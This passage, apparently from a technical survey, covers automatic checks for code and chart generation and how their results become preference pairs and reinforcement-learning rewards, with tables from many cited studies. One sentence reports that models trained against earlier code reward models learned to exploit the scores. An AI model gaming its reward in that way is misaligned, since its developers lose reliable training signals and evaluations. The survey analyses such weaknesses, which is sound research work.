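| Check | What a pass guarantees | What it needs | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compiling and running | The program finishes without crashing on the input tried | The right software and hardware | Usually seconds, but setting up unfamiliar code can take much longer |
| Unit tests | The results are right for the inputs tested | Inputs with expected results, or a property to test | Cheap to run; most of the work is in writing good tests |
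| Comparing query results | The rows match those of the reference query on the databases tried | A reference query and a well-filled database | Cheap to run; an expert has to write and check the reference query |
| Type checker | The program never mixes up the types it distinguishes, if its labels are complete and the language is strict | Type labels, in some languages | Seconds for most programs |
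| Static analyser | None of the analyser's rules produced a warning | A set of rules | Cheap to run; people have to sort out the false alarms |
| Circuit simulation | The outputs are right for the signals tried | A testbench and expected outputs or a reference design | Rises with the size of the circuit and the number of ticks |
| Geometry engine | The measured features are within the limits set | Required dimensions or a reference model | Low for simple parts; someone has to choose the measurements |
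| Proof checker | The formal statement follows from the axioms, provided the kernel has no relevant bug | A formal statement or specification and a complete proof | From seconds to hours on a very large machine, plus the work of writing the proof and reading the statement |

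## Checking charts against their data and descriptions

A program that draws a bar at 48 instead of 50 still runs without errors, so running the code is not enough to check a chart. Pesaran zadeh and colleagues warned in 2024 that raters may overlook such details, and they trained chart-writing models without human labels. However, their method does little to check the facts in a chart.

### Preferring the reference code

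The Text2Chart31 dataset contains 11,128 examples covering 31 plot types in Matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. Each example has a written description of a chart, the code that draws it and the resulting picture, and 8,166 also have a data table. Language models wrote nearly all of this. GPT-3.5-turbo wrote descriptions modelled on a few handwritten ones, GPT-4 wrote the code, and the researchers discarded any code that crashed.

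They then filtered the examples with a cycle-consistency test. A language model read the code and wrote a new description of the chart, and the test compared this with the original description on plot type, data points and other key details. If the original description gives a bar's value as 50 but the code draws it at 48, the new description should give 48, and the comparison can expose the mismatch.

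The test can miss wrong numbers because its instructions allow the new description to name a data file instead of listing the data. If the code loads its values from a file, both descriptions can name that file, and the test then compares no numbers. In one of the paper's examples, the description lists the "first six rows" of a file of coastal temperatures, but none of them match the six rows that the paper prints from the data table.

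In the first of two training stages, the models learned to imitate the reference code. In the second, the researchers built preference pairs automatically, marking the reference code as preferred and the trained model's own code for the same description as rejected. They trained a reward model on these pairs and used PPO, with the usual KL penalty, to train the chart-writing model against it. This stage used only about 500 descriptions for the smaller model and 750 for the larger one.

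A second reward also used cycle consistency. The chart-writing model turned a description into code, a description-writing model turned the code back into a description, and the reward was the similarity of the two descriptions. BERTScore measured this similarity by using a language model's numerical representations to match words with similar meanings. The reward trained only the description-writing model.

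### Failed runs and wrong values

The table shows how often the generated code failed on the 1,423 test descriptions.

| Model | Original model | After imitation | After imitation and reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 Instruct, 8 billion parameters | 35.91% | 16.09% | 14.55% |
| Code Llama Instruct, 13 billion parameters | 39.14% | 9.49% | 9.21% |

Imitation accounts for most of the improvement. Reinforcement learning prevented about 22 more failures in the 8-billion-parameter model and about 4 in the 13-billion-parameter model, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The smaller model also got worse at some kinds of chart, with failures on three-dimensional plots rising from 33 to 42 out of 159.

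An error here means the code didn't run. A chart with a bar at the wrong height counts as a success, so these numbers don't show whether the method fixed the small details that motivated it.

The preference pairs weren't well suited to teaching those details either. Each label recorded only that GPT-4 wrote one program and the model in training wrote the other, so it marked the model's program as worse even if that program was equally correct or fixed a mistake of GPT-4's. The reward model also scored the code without the description or the data table, so it couldn't detect that a 48 in the script should be 50. It could learn what GPT-4's code tends to look like, which may help a model avoid writing code that crashes.

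The same pairs would be more useful for training a reward model that also received the description as input. The reference code is probably right more often than the model's code, so the reward model could then learn from wrong values in the rejected program.

Pesaran zadeh and colleagues also asked three crowdworkers to compare plots from the 8-billion-parameter model and GPT-3.5-turbo for each of 155 descriptions. The workers chose the plot closer to the reference plot or declared a tie. The 8-billion-parameter model won on 39 descriptions and lost on 32. The workers' agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.519, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

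That is only moderate agreement, which fits the argument that plots are hard to judge. But the workers judged overall resemblance, including visual appearance, so some of their disagreements may have been about taste. The researchers didn't train a model on human labels for comparison, so we don't know whether their automatic labels were better.

### Reading what the program draws

Most later work on checking charts deals with a slightly different task, in which a model sees a picture of a chart and writes code to reproduce it. The original code serves as the reference, so a check can run both programs and compare the charts they draw.

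Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) do this in *MM-ReCoder* by intercepting Matplotlib's drawing functions. When a program draws text, for example, a wrapper records the text before Matplotlib draws it. This gives the exact text without having to recognise letters in a picture. The check compares the text, the chart type, the colours and the number of rows and columns of panels. Each comparison gives a score from 0 to 1, and the reward is the average of these scores. Text and chart type are scored with F1, which falls when an expected item is missing or an extra one is present.

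One chart got the full score of 1 even though its labels overlapped, because the check recorded the right words but didn't measure whether they were readable. Tang and colleagues also warn that a model trained only on these rules may draw inaccurate data points, since none of the four comparisons includes bar heights.

The rule-based score uses four comparisons from ChartMimic, a benchmark that tests how well models reproduce charts, and several other studies report the same score. A higher score doesn't show that a model gets more data values right.

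Another approach is to have a language model list a chart's attributes from its code. Zheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Visual-to-Code Generation via Symbolic Rewards and Reference-Guided Code Optimization*, use a small language model for this when training their own model, UniCoder. The reward is

R_attr = (number of generated attributes found in the reference) / (number of reference attributes + ε)

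where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Suppose the original chart has ten attributes, and the generated chart has the same ten plus five invented labels. The score is still 10/10, or 1, because the formula doesn't penalise extra attributes. An F1 score would be 0.8.

The paper mentions axis limits as one possible attribute, but its extraction prompt covers only text and colours. A bar's height therefore has no effect unless the chart also prints the value. The approach does work beyond Matplotlib, and Zheng and colleagues also use it for web pages and vector graphics.

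A third check compares the drawn shapes. *ChartEditor* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2025) matches each shape in the generated chart with one in the reference so that the total similarity is as high as possible. It then divides the total by the number of shapes in whichever chart has more, so extra shapes lower the score. For shapes such as bars, similarity is intersection over union, the area the two shapes share divided by the total area they cover. If a bar is drawn at 48 instead of 50 but has the correct width and position, its similarity to the correct bar is 48/50, or 0.96.

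### Comparing the numbers

*Breaking the SFT Plateau* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a training method, multimodal structured reinforcement learning (MSRL), whose check does include data values. Code can define the same data in many ways, so the researchers kept only training charts whose data was in simple lists or dictionaries, and converted generated code to a standard form before extracting the values. A value passes if it is within 5% of the original, so for a bar at 50, the check accepts anything from 47.5 to 52.5.

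This tolerance is reasonable when the model has only a picture, since it often can't read the exact value. If the request includes the data table, there's no good reason to accept 48.

*Chart Specification* (He, Dai and colleagues, 2026) uses a score that falls as the numerical error grows. A chart gets credit for its data only if the chart type and the number and arrangement of panels are right. For bar and line charts, a language model extracts the values from the code. For box plots and network graphs, whose code often calculates what it draws, the check runs the program and inspects the objects Matplotlib creates.

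When the data table is available, a much simpler check is possible. For a plain bar chart with its bars in the same order as the table, two lines of Python are enough:

```
drawn = [bar.get_height() for bar in ax.patches]
correct = drawn == list(table["sales"])
```

The first line collects the bar heights, and the second compares them with the sales column. If one bar is at 48 instead of 50, `correct` is false.

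This works only if the chart should show the table's own numbers. If it should show yearly averages, someone has to specify that calculation first. Otherwise the check couldn't determine which chart is right in a case like the two film charts, where ChatGPT averaged the budgets in one and added them up in the other. The check also ignores the axis, so it would miss a chart that has every bar at the right height but the wrong numbers beside the tick marks.

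### Comparing pictures

Checks can also compare the finished pictures, which avoids interpreting the code. One way is to compare image embeddings, which are lists of numbers calculated so that similar pictures get similar lists. CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions, is commonly used to produce them.

Zheng and colleagues give two examples of CLIP similarity staying high despite factual errors. On a scale with a maximum of 1, a chart with wrong axis labels and shifted data points scored 0.91 against the original, and a web page with wrong prices and product names scored 0.94. They chose these examples to illustrate the problem, so the examples don't show how common it is. But CLIP learned from captions, and a caption rarely depends on whether one bar is at 48 or 50.

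Comparing the pictures pixel by pixel detects the wrong bar, but it also penalises harmless changes, often much more heavily. Suppose a plot is 600 pixels wide and 400 high, with an axis from 0 to 100 and twelve bars, each 40 pixels wide and on average 200 pixels high. Drawing one bar at 48 instead of 50 makes it 8 pixels shorter, so 320 pixels change colour. Moving all the bars 2 pixels to the right changes two columns of pixels at each side of every bar, or about 9,600 pixels. If all the bars have the same colour, the usual measure, mean squared error, penalises the invisible shift 30 times as much as the wrong value.

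### Asking a vision-language model

A vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, can assess qualities that are hard to express as rules. Tang et al. and Ma et al. both used Qwen2.5-VL-72B to compare each generated chart with the original and score its type, layout, text, data, style and clarity. Such a model can penalise overlapping labels and, in principle, wrong values.

It isn't clear how well such judges catch small errors. In *Aligning Text, Code, and Vision* (Rahman, Islam and colleagues, 2026), two people rated charts that several models had produced for 236 questions, and their ratings of chart correctness had a correlation of 0.88 with GPT-4o's. But the models ranged from poor to fairly good, and a judge can reach a high correlation by telling bad charts from good ones while missing most small mistakes.

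Ma and colleagues inspected 100 charts to which GPT-4.1-mini had given the lowest score, 0, and agreed with it on more than 90. The inspection didn't cover charts the judge had accepted. Chen and colleagues, however, report that judges of this kind often hallucinate. None of these tests measured how often a judge catches a single wrong value.

Vision-language models have also had trouble finding faults in their own charts. Tang and colleagues showed models the charts their code had drawn and asked them to revise the code. Among charts whose code ran both before and after revision, Qwen3-VL-235B raised the rule-based score for 13.4% and lowered it for 13.5%. GPT-4o raised the score for 22.4% and lowered it for 12.0%. Newer models may well do better.

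Koh, Yoon and colleagues (2024) doubt that chart quality can be checked against a reference. In *C²*, they call chart evaluation "inherently subjective" because many designs can suit the same request. Their system uses a language model to turn each request into yes-or-no questions about the chart, then scores the chart from the answers. When GPT-4o drew four charts and the system picked the highest-scoring one, 65 of 77 people preferred it to a chart from a single attempt.

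The study is right to treat the choice between a line chart and a bar chart as a matter of taste, but whether a bar matches its table is a matter of fact. The study measured what people preferred, so a wrong value would have counted against a chart only if someone had noticed it.

### Combining checks

Tang and colleagues varied the weights of the rules and the vision-language judge in the reward. The remaining 0.1 was for following the required output format. The last two columns are scores on ChartMimic, the second assigned by GPT-4o.

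| Weight of rules | Weight of judge | Rule-based score | GPT-4o's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0 | 84.8 | 78.6 |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 84.3 | 83.7 |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 84.2 | 85.3 |
| 0 | 0.9 | 78.2 | 83.8 |

Combining the rule-based reward with the judge's gave good results on both scores, even when the judge had only a small weight. But the rule-based score is the same measure as the rule-based reward, and GPT-4o's score is similar to the judge's, so the experiment mostly shows that a model gets better at whatever the reward measures.

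In the MSRL experiments, a judge alone did almost as well as the combination:

| Reward | Rule-based score | GPT-4o's score | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (imitation only) | 73.0 | 77.6 | – |
| Rules | 78.1 | 82.7 | 240 |
| Judge | 79.1 | 84.0 | 1,344 |
| Rules, then rules and judge | 79.5 | 83.8 | 912 |

The combination's main benefit was that it needed about a third less computing time than the judge alone. Ma and colleagues started from a model that had already imitated 2.8 million charts, far more than Tang and colleagues used. That model may have been good at copying labels and colours before this training, which would explain why it needed the rules less.

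He and colleagues' experiments are the most useful for interpreting Text2Chart31's error rates. They show that a fall in failed runs is poor evidence that charts have become more accurate. When the reward depended only on the output format and on whether the code ran, the share of ChartMimic programs that ran rose from 69.2% to 97.3%. But on a second benchmark, Plot2Code, the score for matching the original chart's text fell from 47.1 to 36.8. The full reward, which included structure and data, raised the text score to 50.3, and 90.2% of the ChartMimic programs ran.

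The structure and data checks also depended on each other. The text score reached only 43.3 without the rule that withholds credit for data when the overall structure is wrong. UniCoder's rule-based score on ChartMimic was 70.4 with CLIP similarity as the only reward and 76.1 with the full reward, which included the extracted attributes.

Rahman and colleagues' system, RL-Text2Vis, handles a task closer to everyday use. It takes a question and a data table, and returns a short answer and code for a chart. In one example, the model had to find the year in which the share of renewable energy grew most. The untrained model plotted the quantity instead of the share, and gave the wrong year.

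Half of the reward depends on how well the answer matches a stored one, as judged by a language model. A quarter depends on whether the code runs and matches the intent of the question, and the last quarter on how a vision-language model rates the chart. An output that isn't in the required format gets no reward. An output passed the final test only if the answer was right, the code ran, and GPT-4o rated the chart at least 3.5 out of 5 for both readability and correctness.

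The untrained 7-billion-parameter model passed on 13% of the test questions. Training with the full reward raised this to 22%, but training with any one component alone left it between 11% and 14%. This is partly because a pass requires everything to be right at once. For instance, rewarding only the answer raised the share of correct answers from 27% to 30%, while the average rating for chart correctness fell from 2.69 to 2.63.

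Comparing the model's answer with the stored answer is a factual check, and it can expose a chart of the wrong quantity if the answer and the chart come from the same calculation. But it tests only the answer to the question, so a chart can have one bar at the wrong height even when the accompanying answer gives the right year. RL-Text2Vis has the data table, but its reward relies on models' judgements of the chart and doesn't compare the drawn values with the table directly.

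### One bar at 48

Here is how each check would treat a twelve-bar chart that has no printed values and shows one bar at 48 instead of 50. The studies didn't run this test, so the results are inferred from how the checks work.

| Check | Result | Error caught? |
|---|---|---|
| Running the code | The code runs | No |
| Reward model of Pesaran zadeh and colleagues | It scores the code without the table or description | No |
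| Cycle consistency test | The descriptions disagree if both list the values | Possibly, but not if the code loads a file |
| Text, type, colour and layout (Tang and colleagues) | Full score | No |
| Extracted text and colours (Zheng and colleagues) | Full score | No |
| Values within 5% (Ma and colleagues) | The value is 4% too low, so it passes | No |
| Graded numerical error (He and colleagues) | A slightly lower score | Yes |
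| Overlap of shapes (Chen and colleagues) | 0.96 for the bar, 0.997 on average for all twelve | Yes |
| CLIP similarity | Probably almost unchanged | Probably not |
| Pixel comparison | A small penalty | Yes, but harmless shifts can cost far more |
| Vision-language model | The judge has to read the value off the bar | Unknown |
| Drawn heights compared with the table | 48 does not equal 50 | Yes |

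Checks that read text are more useful when the chart prints its values, because a "48" in place of a "50" would lower the text score. But a bar drawn at 48 and labeled "50" would still get a full text score.

The effect of a small deduction on training depends on what else varies between the outputs. All the reinforcement learning methods after Text2Chart31 described here use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several outputs for the same request, subtracts the group's average reward from each output's reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose eight charts are identical except that one has the bar at 48, and the overlap check gives that one 0.997 and the others 1. The adjusted reward is about -2.6 for the faulty chart and about +0.4 for each of the others. A deduction of 0.5 would have produced the same adjusted rewards.

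In practice, the eight charts would also differ in their colours, labels and layout. If those differences give the rewards a standard deviation of 0.05, the wrong bar lowers its chart's adjusted reward by only about 0.07. Training would then mostly teach the model about colours and labels.

Failing any chart with a wrong value would make the error count for more, but if all eight charts fail, they get the same reward and the model learns nothing from them. When all the outputs in a group are poor, Zheng and colleagues replace the worst one with the reference code. Without this step, the share of UniCoder's ChartMimic programs that ran fell from 86.4% to 79.6%.

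## Turning check results into training data

Developers can train a model on check results in two ways. They can pair an output that passed with one that failed, which gives the same kind of data as a rater's preference label, or they can use each result directly as a reward.

### Building preference pairs

To build pairs, developers need a set of tasks and a check that works on all of them. The steps are:

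1. Take a task and have the model write n outputs for it.
2. Run the check on every output.
3. Remove duplicates, such as programs that differ only in spacing.
4. Pair each output that passed with each one that failed, and mark the pass as preferred.
5. Keep the pairs whose two outputs are similar in length and style.
6. Train the model on the pairs with DPO, or use them to train a reward model.

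Suppose a model writes eight programs to add up a list of prices, and three pass and five fail. Pairing each passing program with each failing one gives 3 × 5 = 15 pairs. If two of the failing programs are the same loop with the stray "- 1", removing one copy leaves 3 × 4 = 12 pairs.

If k of n programs pass, they yield k(n - k) pass-fail pairs, so eight programs give 16 pairs if four pass but only 7 if one does. Tasks that the model solves about half the time will dominate the data unless developers limit the pairs per task. Nechnech, Kim and colleagues keep at most one pass and one failure per task in *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (2026).

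The two outputs in a pair need to match in length and style because a label doesn't record which difference between them mattered. Chen, Huang and colleagues saw the effect of this when they trained RightDiff, their model that lists differences before judging. When they rewarded it only for choosing the right answer, its accuracy rose from 74.5% to 75.1%, but the share of human-confirmed reasons it found fell from 68.3% to 54.1%.

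*VL-RewardBench* (2024), a test for models that judge answers about images, pairs two answers only if their word counts differ by less than 10% of the shorter one. Suppose three passing programs are 60, 70 and 150 words long, and five failing ones are 62, 65, 72, 145 and 300. This rule keeps only 5 of the 15 possible pairs. Developers who need to keep more pairs can instead remove some of the misleading cues. Liu and colleagues, for example, deleted the comments from model-written training pairs and from CodePrefBench.

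### When every program passes or every program fails

A task gives no pairs if all eight programs have the same result. If the model solves a task with probability p, the chance of this happening in n independent attempts is

p^n + (1 - p)^n

If the model solves a task 5% of the time, the chance that every attempt fails is about 66% with eight attempts and 36% with 20. So the method loses many of the hardest tasks, and sampling more programs recovers only some of them.

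When every program passes, the model may have nothing left to learn from the task, or the tests may be too weak. Correct programs can still differ in speed, so developers can pair a fast one with a slow one.

Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), a relative of DPO, learns from single outputs labelled good or bad rather than from pairs, so in principle it could use a task where all eight outputs failed. *PLUM* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2024) tried both DPO and KTO but dropped such tasks anyway, to keep the model from drifting too far from its starting point.

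### Using the result as a reward

By 2022, researchers were already rewarding code models for passing tests, with methods such as CodeRL. *Tulu 3* introduced the term "verifiable rewards" in 2024. The same year, the DeepSeekMath paper introduced GRPO. PPO usually trains a second model, the critic, to estimate the expected reward, while GRPO uses the average reward of a group of outputs instead. DeepSeek-R1 combined GRPO with right-or-wrong rewards in 2025. He et al. credit this line of work with enabling strong step-by-step reasoning in mathematics and code, and list several later variants, such as DAPO, that make training more stable.

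For the eight price programs, each pass earns a reward of 1 and each failure 0. The mean is 3/8 = 0.375, and the standard deviation is the square root of 0.375 × 0.625, or 0.484. GRPO's adjusted rewards are:

- each pass gets (1 - 0.375) / 0.484 = +1.29
- each failure gets (0 - 0.375) / 0.484 = -0.77

Training then makes the three passing programs more likely and the five failing ones less likely, in proportion to these numbers. If only one program had passed, its number would have been +2.65, so a rare success counts for more than a common one. GRPO also limits how far one batch can move the model. Under a typical setting, once a passing program is 20% more likely than when the model wrote it, raising its probability further does not improve the training objective.

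As in the chart example, a group with equal rewards provides no training signal, so neither GRPO nor pairing can use those tasks. To address this when training RightDiff by reinforcement learning, Chen, Huang and colleagues kept only comparisons that the model had judged correctly in two to six of eight attempts.

### Experiments with passing and failing programs

*PLUM* follows the pairing recipe fairly closely, except that it pairs passing and failing programs at random. GPT-4 wrote three to five tests and a solution for each task, and the researchers discarded any tests that the solution failed. The model being trained then wrote 20 programs for most tasks. The researchers removed programs that didn't run and labelled the rest by whether they passed every test.

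Training with KTO raised the average pass rate of all six models tested, by between 1.0 and 4.8 percentage points, on HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of short Python tasks, and on stricter versions of both. Training the models to imitate only the passing programs improved just two of the six, so the failing programs evidently added useful information.

Using only programs that crashed as the rejected outputs usually gave worse results than using programs that ran but returned wrong answers, and sometimes worse results than no training at all.

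*CodeDPO* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) addressed the problem that a model's tests can be wrong. For each task, a model wrote 15 programs and 15 tests, each with a starting score of 1. Over ten rounds, a program gained more from passing high-scoring tests, and a test gained more if high-scoring programs passed it. The researchers paired high-scoring programs with low-scoring ones, which gave 93,000 pairs for correctness and 21,000 more for speed.

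They compared several ways of choosing pairs by training a small model, DeepSeekCoder-1.3B, on each:

| How the pairs were chosen | Pass rate on HumanEval |
|---|---|
| No training | 31.5% |
| At random | 21.3% |
| Passing all tests against failing any | 34.8% |
| Most tests passed against fewest | 37.2% |
| Weighted scores | 42.1% |

Training on random pairs hurt performance, so the gains didn't come merely from training on more code. The weighted scores helped most, but they measure agreement between programs and tests. If most of the programs and tests reflect the same misunderstanding, programs with that misunderstanding will score higher.

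Imitating the best program for each task reached 39.0%, so most of the gain over the untrained model did not require training on failed programs. The small model here had not yet been trained to follow instructions, and it was imitating a stronger model's programs. The *PLUM* models already had that training and were imitating their own programs, which may explain why the two results seem to conflict.

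### Cost and stability

Pairs are cheap. Zhang, Li and colleagues spent about $80 on building their dataset. At the $6.10 per pair that Liu and colleagues estimated for human labels, the same 114,000 pairs would cost roughly $695,000. (Neither figure includes training the model.)

Reinforcement learning takes more computation because the model has to keep writing new programs. In *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) used 16 programs for each of 64 problems in every update. Over 768 updates, each run had to test about 786,000 programs.

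The best direct comparison of the two routes is *Aletheia* (Venkatkrishna, Paul and Gurevych, 2026), which trained models to judge code by picking the one correct program out of two to five, with test results as the labels. GRPO gave the best results overall, but DPO needed much less compute. DPO did far worse at 1.5 billion parameters, but the gap narrowed at 7 and 14 billion, where DPO matched or beat the alternatives on some of the harder tests. The researchers suggest that the smallest model picked the correct program so rarely before training that a fixed set of good examples was too unlike its own outputs. A model that writes code may behave differently, but the result is a reason to try DPO first when the model is already fairly good.

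DPO can make correct programs less likely because its training objective depends only on the gap between the two programs' probabilities. If the probability of the correct loop falls from 10% to 8% while that of the faulty loop falls from 10% to 2%, the gap grows and the objective improves. The lost probability goes to other programs, which may be worse. A common remedy is to add a term that rewards the model for keeping the preferred output likely, as Zhang, Li and colleagues did.

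DPO's pairs also go out of date, since they show mistakes that the model made before training. Zhang, Diao and colleagues repeated the whole cycle with fresh programs, but most of the benefit came from the first round. On problems from the programming site LeetCode, one round of DPO raised one model's pass rate from 33.9% to 36.7%, and repeating the cycle raised it to 37.2%. A weaker model's pass rate rose from 19.4% to 22.2%, then to 23.3%.

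A reward model trained on check results can score programs that have no tests. *SWE-RM* (2025) describes one trained on attempted software repairs, each labelled by whether it passed its tests. According to *CodeScaler* (2026), earlier reward models for code did worse in reinforcement learning than running the tests, partly because training was unstable and the models being trained learned to exploit the scores. The paper's own reward model consistently beat test-based rewards, which suggests that the earlier failures came more from those particular models than from the approach.

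Rewarding a model directly for passing tests doesn't always work better than training it by imitation. *LUMOS* (2026) found clear advantages for verifiable rewards in mathematics but no consistent advantage on the coding benchmarks HumanEval and MBPP, where imitation sometimes did better.

### Partial scores

A program that passes nine tests out of ten looks closer to correct than one that passes none, but an all-or-nothing reward gives both 0. Li and colleagues tested using the share of tests passed as the reward instead. The table shows the percentage of test problems solved in one attempt and in at least one of 16 attempts. RLOO is similar to GRPO, but it compares each program's reward with the average reward of the other programs and doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

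| Model and algorithm | One attempt, all-or-nothing reward | One attempt, share of tests | 16 attempts, all-or-nothing reward | 16 attempts, share of tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GRPO | 40.6 | 40.9 | 57.6 | 55.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, RLOO | 41.0 | 40.8 | 58.8 | 57.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 46.4 | 44.2 | 59.1 | 56.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GRPO | 22.9 | 22.8 | 30.5 | 28.8 |

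Partial scores sped up early training in the first of these runs but didn't reliably improve the final result. With 16 attempts, they gave slightly worse results every time. Giving harder tests more weight didn't help, and neither did switching to the all-or-nothing reward after a third of the training.

Li and colleagues argue that this happens because the share of tests passed is a poor measure of how close a program is to being correct. In the price function example, the loop with the stray "- 1" passed two of the three unit tests. A correct loop with a misspelled variable name in its last line crashes on all three, although fixing it takes one keystroke. Suppose a group has four programs of each kind. With partial scores, the mean reward and the standard deviation are both 1/3, so each faulty loop gets +1 and each misspelled program gets -1. Training would then make the loop that stops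 one item early more common. With an all-or-nothing reward, all eight programs would score 0 and the model would learn nothing from this group, which is better than reinforcing the faulty loop.

*Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) reports the opposite result for programs that come with a proof of correctness. The verifier splits the proof into separate statements, and the reward depends on how many it can confirm. This graded reward reached 93.5% on writing verified code, against 71.0% for an all-or-nothing reward. On repairing the annotations that a proof needs, the scores were much closer, at 76.7% and 75.2%. Partial credit may work better here because a confirmed statement holds for every input, while a program can pass a test by luck.

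Another way to use partial results is to test the parts of a program separately. Nechnech and colleagues split each reference solution into several functions and had a model write tests for each one. They then put each generated function into the reference program and ran its tests, so they could tell whether that function was wrong even if the other generated functions were too. Their version of KTO rewards the functions that pass and penalises only those that fail.

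The labels located the faults. Replacing the functions that had failed with the reference versions repaired 74.9% of failing programs, compared with 32.9% for functions picked at random and 1.2% for functions that had passed. The effect on training was smaller. For a 3-billion-parameter model, the pass rate on the hard part of BigCodeBench rose from 11.5% with ordinary KTO to 12.8% with this method. That is a gain of two tasks out of 148, although the method stayed ahead of KTO in three separate runs.

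Nechnech and colleagues also replaced the test results with judgments from a language model, GPT-5.4 mini. The model rejected 94.1% of the functions that failed the tests, but it also rejected 47.8% of those that passed. Training on its judgments gave worse results than training on the test results.

### What each label certifies

Test results aren't the only source of pairs. The table lists four common sources and what developers can safely conclude from each label.

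| Source | What the label certifies | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Test results | The preferred program passed every test and the other failed at least one | The preferred program may fail on an input that nobody tested |
| Reference against sample | The preferred output is the stored reference | The sample may be equally good or better |
| Corrected against uncorrected code | A person or model revised the code, and someone judged the revision better | The revision may be cosmetic or add a new error |
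| Planted error | Someone altered an artifact believed to be correct | The alteration may make no difference |

Each chart pair in Text2Chart31 consists of a reference and a sample. Liu and colleagues used corrected code to train CodeFavor, a model that picks the better of two programs. They took 20,641 pairs from commits to real software projects and another 41,595 from a larger model's revisions of a smaller model's programs. A language model judged whether each change was an improvement, and no tests confirmed its judgements. These pairs can cover programs that are hard to run, but the labels are only as reliable as that model's judgement.

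Planted errors seem well suited to teaching a model about small factual errors, because the correct and faulty versions can be identical apart from one detail. Contractors planted bugs by hand for OpenAI's study of critiques, and software can plant them by swapping a plus for a minus or changing a loop's limit. *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (2026) keeps an altered program only if it fails the tests, which ensures that the change matters. It also adds rewritten versions that fail in the same way, so that a model can't recognise the faulty program by its length or variable names.

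In *PLUM*, however, planted errors made code models worse. The researchers altered passing programs automatically, with changes that included off-by-one errors and swapped arguments, and used the altered versions as the failures. These are average pass rates on the HumanEval and MBPP tests:

| Model | Before training | Trained on its own failures | Trained on planted errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeQwen1.5-Chat | 76.8 | 79.3 | 73.9 |
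| DeepSeek-Coder-Instruct | 71.8 | 76.2 | 69.4 |
| Magicoder-DS | 66.1 | 70.9 | 61.2 |
| Magicoder-S-DS | 71.9 | 76.0 | 71.6 |

Planted errors have worked better in mathematics. In *Subtle Errors in Reasoning*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2024) had a model insert small errors into its own correct solutions, such as a wrong sum or a missing term, changing about ten tokens in each step. They then trained the same model with DPO on pairs of original and altered solutions, together with ordinary pairs of right and wrong solutions. With Qwen2-7B, accuracy rose from 85.4% to 88.4% on GSM8K and from 52.2% to 59.9% on MATH, a harder set of problems. *SeaPO* (2025) reports a gain of almost four points from DPO with inserted errors, averaged over several kinds of task.

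The most likely explanation for the difference is the source of the errors. Xu and colleagues let the model choose what to change, so the errors probably resembled its own mistakes, while the *PLUM* software made changes that a model might never make. Training on such unlikely errors takes up examples that could have targeted the model's real ones. Xu and colleagues also added a term to keep the correct solutions from becoming less likely, which they say happens easily when two solutions are nearly identical. Nobody seems to have tested these factors separately, so developers who plant errors would be wise to include some of the model's own failures.

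### Check-built labels against human labels

No one seems to have published a study that trains the same code model once on human labels and once on test results for the same programs. *Where and What to Reward?* compared a preference reward model with a verifier, but not two sets of labels for the same outputs.

The closest comparison comes from mathematics. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) compares reward models that score each step of a solution. One learned from about 264,000 examples labelled by people. Another learned from 860,000 examples labelled automatically. To label each step, a model finished the solution from that step eight times, and the step counted as correct if any attempt reached the right final answer. A third learned from the same 860,000 examples, with labels from a language model.

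| Source of labels | Accuracy when choosing the best of eight solutions | Score for finding the first wrong step (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic, from final answers | 65.9% | 40.1 |
| Language model | 65.3% | 46.5 |
| People | 64.9% | 56.5 |

The automatic labels were slightly better for choosing a solution, but the human labels were far better for finding the error, even though the human-labelled dataset had less than a third as many examples. Taking the most common answer among the eight solutions scored 66.2%, so none of the reward models was much use for choosing a solution. The datasets also differed in their problems and solutions, so the labels may not explain the whole gap.

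People did well here partly because they followed detailed instructions and judged one step at a time, which is much easier than comparing two whole programs. *SCAN* (2025) explains that automatic labels of this kind measure how likely the model is to succeed from a given step, rather than whether the step is right. A model can make a mistake in one step and still reach the right answer, or fail to finish a solution that was correct so far.

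Zhang, Zheng and colleagues kept only the solutions for which the automatic method and the language model agreed on where the error was. This left about 40% of the data, but a reward model trained on it found errors much better than one trained on all the automatic labels.

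## Where automatic checks go wrong

A label built from a check's result is wrong whenever the check is wrong, either because it passed a faulty output or because it failed a correct one. One number combines the two kinds of error:

J = (share of correct outputs passed) - (share of wrong outputs passed)

Statisticians call J Youden's index. A perfect check passes every correct output and no wrong ones, so its J is 1. A check that flips a coin passes half of each, so its J is 0. If wrong outputs pass more often than correct ones, J is negative.

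J can be used to compare checks with people, as long as the people accept or reject outputs one at a time. For example, a test suite that passes 95% of correct programs and 10% of wrong ones has a J of 0.85, while a rater who accepts 95% of correct programs and 60% of wrong ones has a J of 0.35. These numbers are made up, but 60% is plausible, since the evaluators in Wen and colleagues' experiment accepted 48 to 70% of the trained models' wrong outputs.

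If 500 of 1,000 programs are correct, the test suite passes 475 correct programs and 50 wrong ones, so 90% of its passes are right. The rater accepts the same 475 and another 300 that are wrong, so only 61% of her acceptances are right. On harder problems, if only 50 of the 1,000 programs are correct, the test suite passes about 48 of them and 95 wrong ones, so two-thirds of its passes are wrong even though its J is still 0.85.

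### How random errors affect training

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what a faulty check does to training with GRPO. If a pass earns 1 and a failure 0, correct outputs earn J more than wrong ones on average. GRPO then divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, σ, which turns the difference into J/σ. Let p be the probability that the model gives a wrong output to a particular request. In the simplest version of the analysis, p changes during training at the rate

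dp/dt = -η (J / σ) p² (1 - p)²

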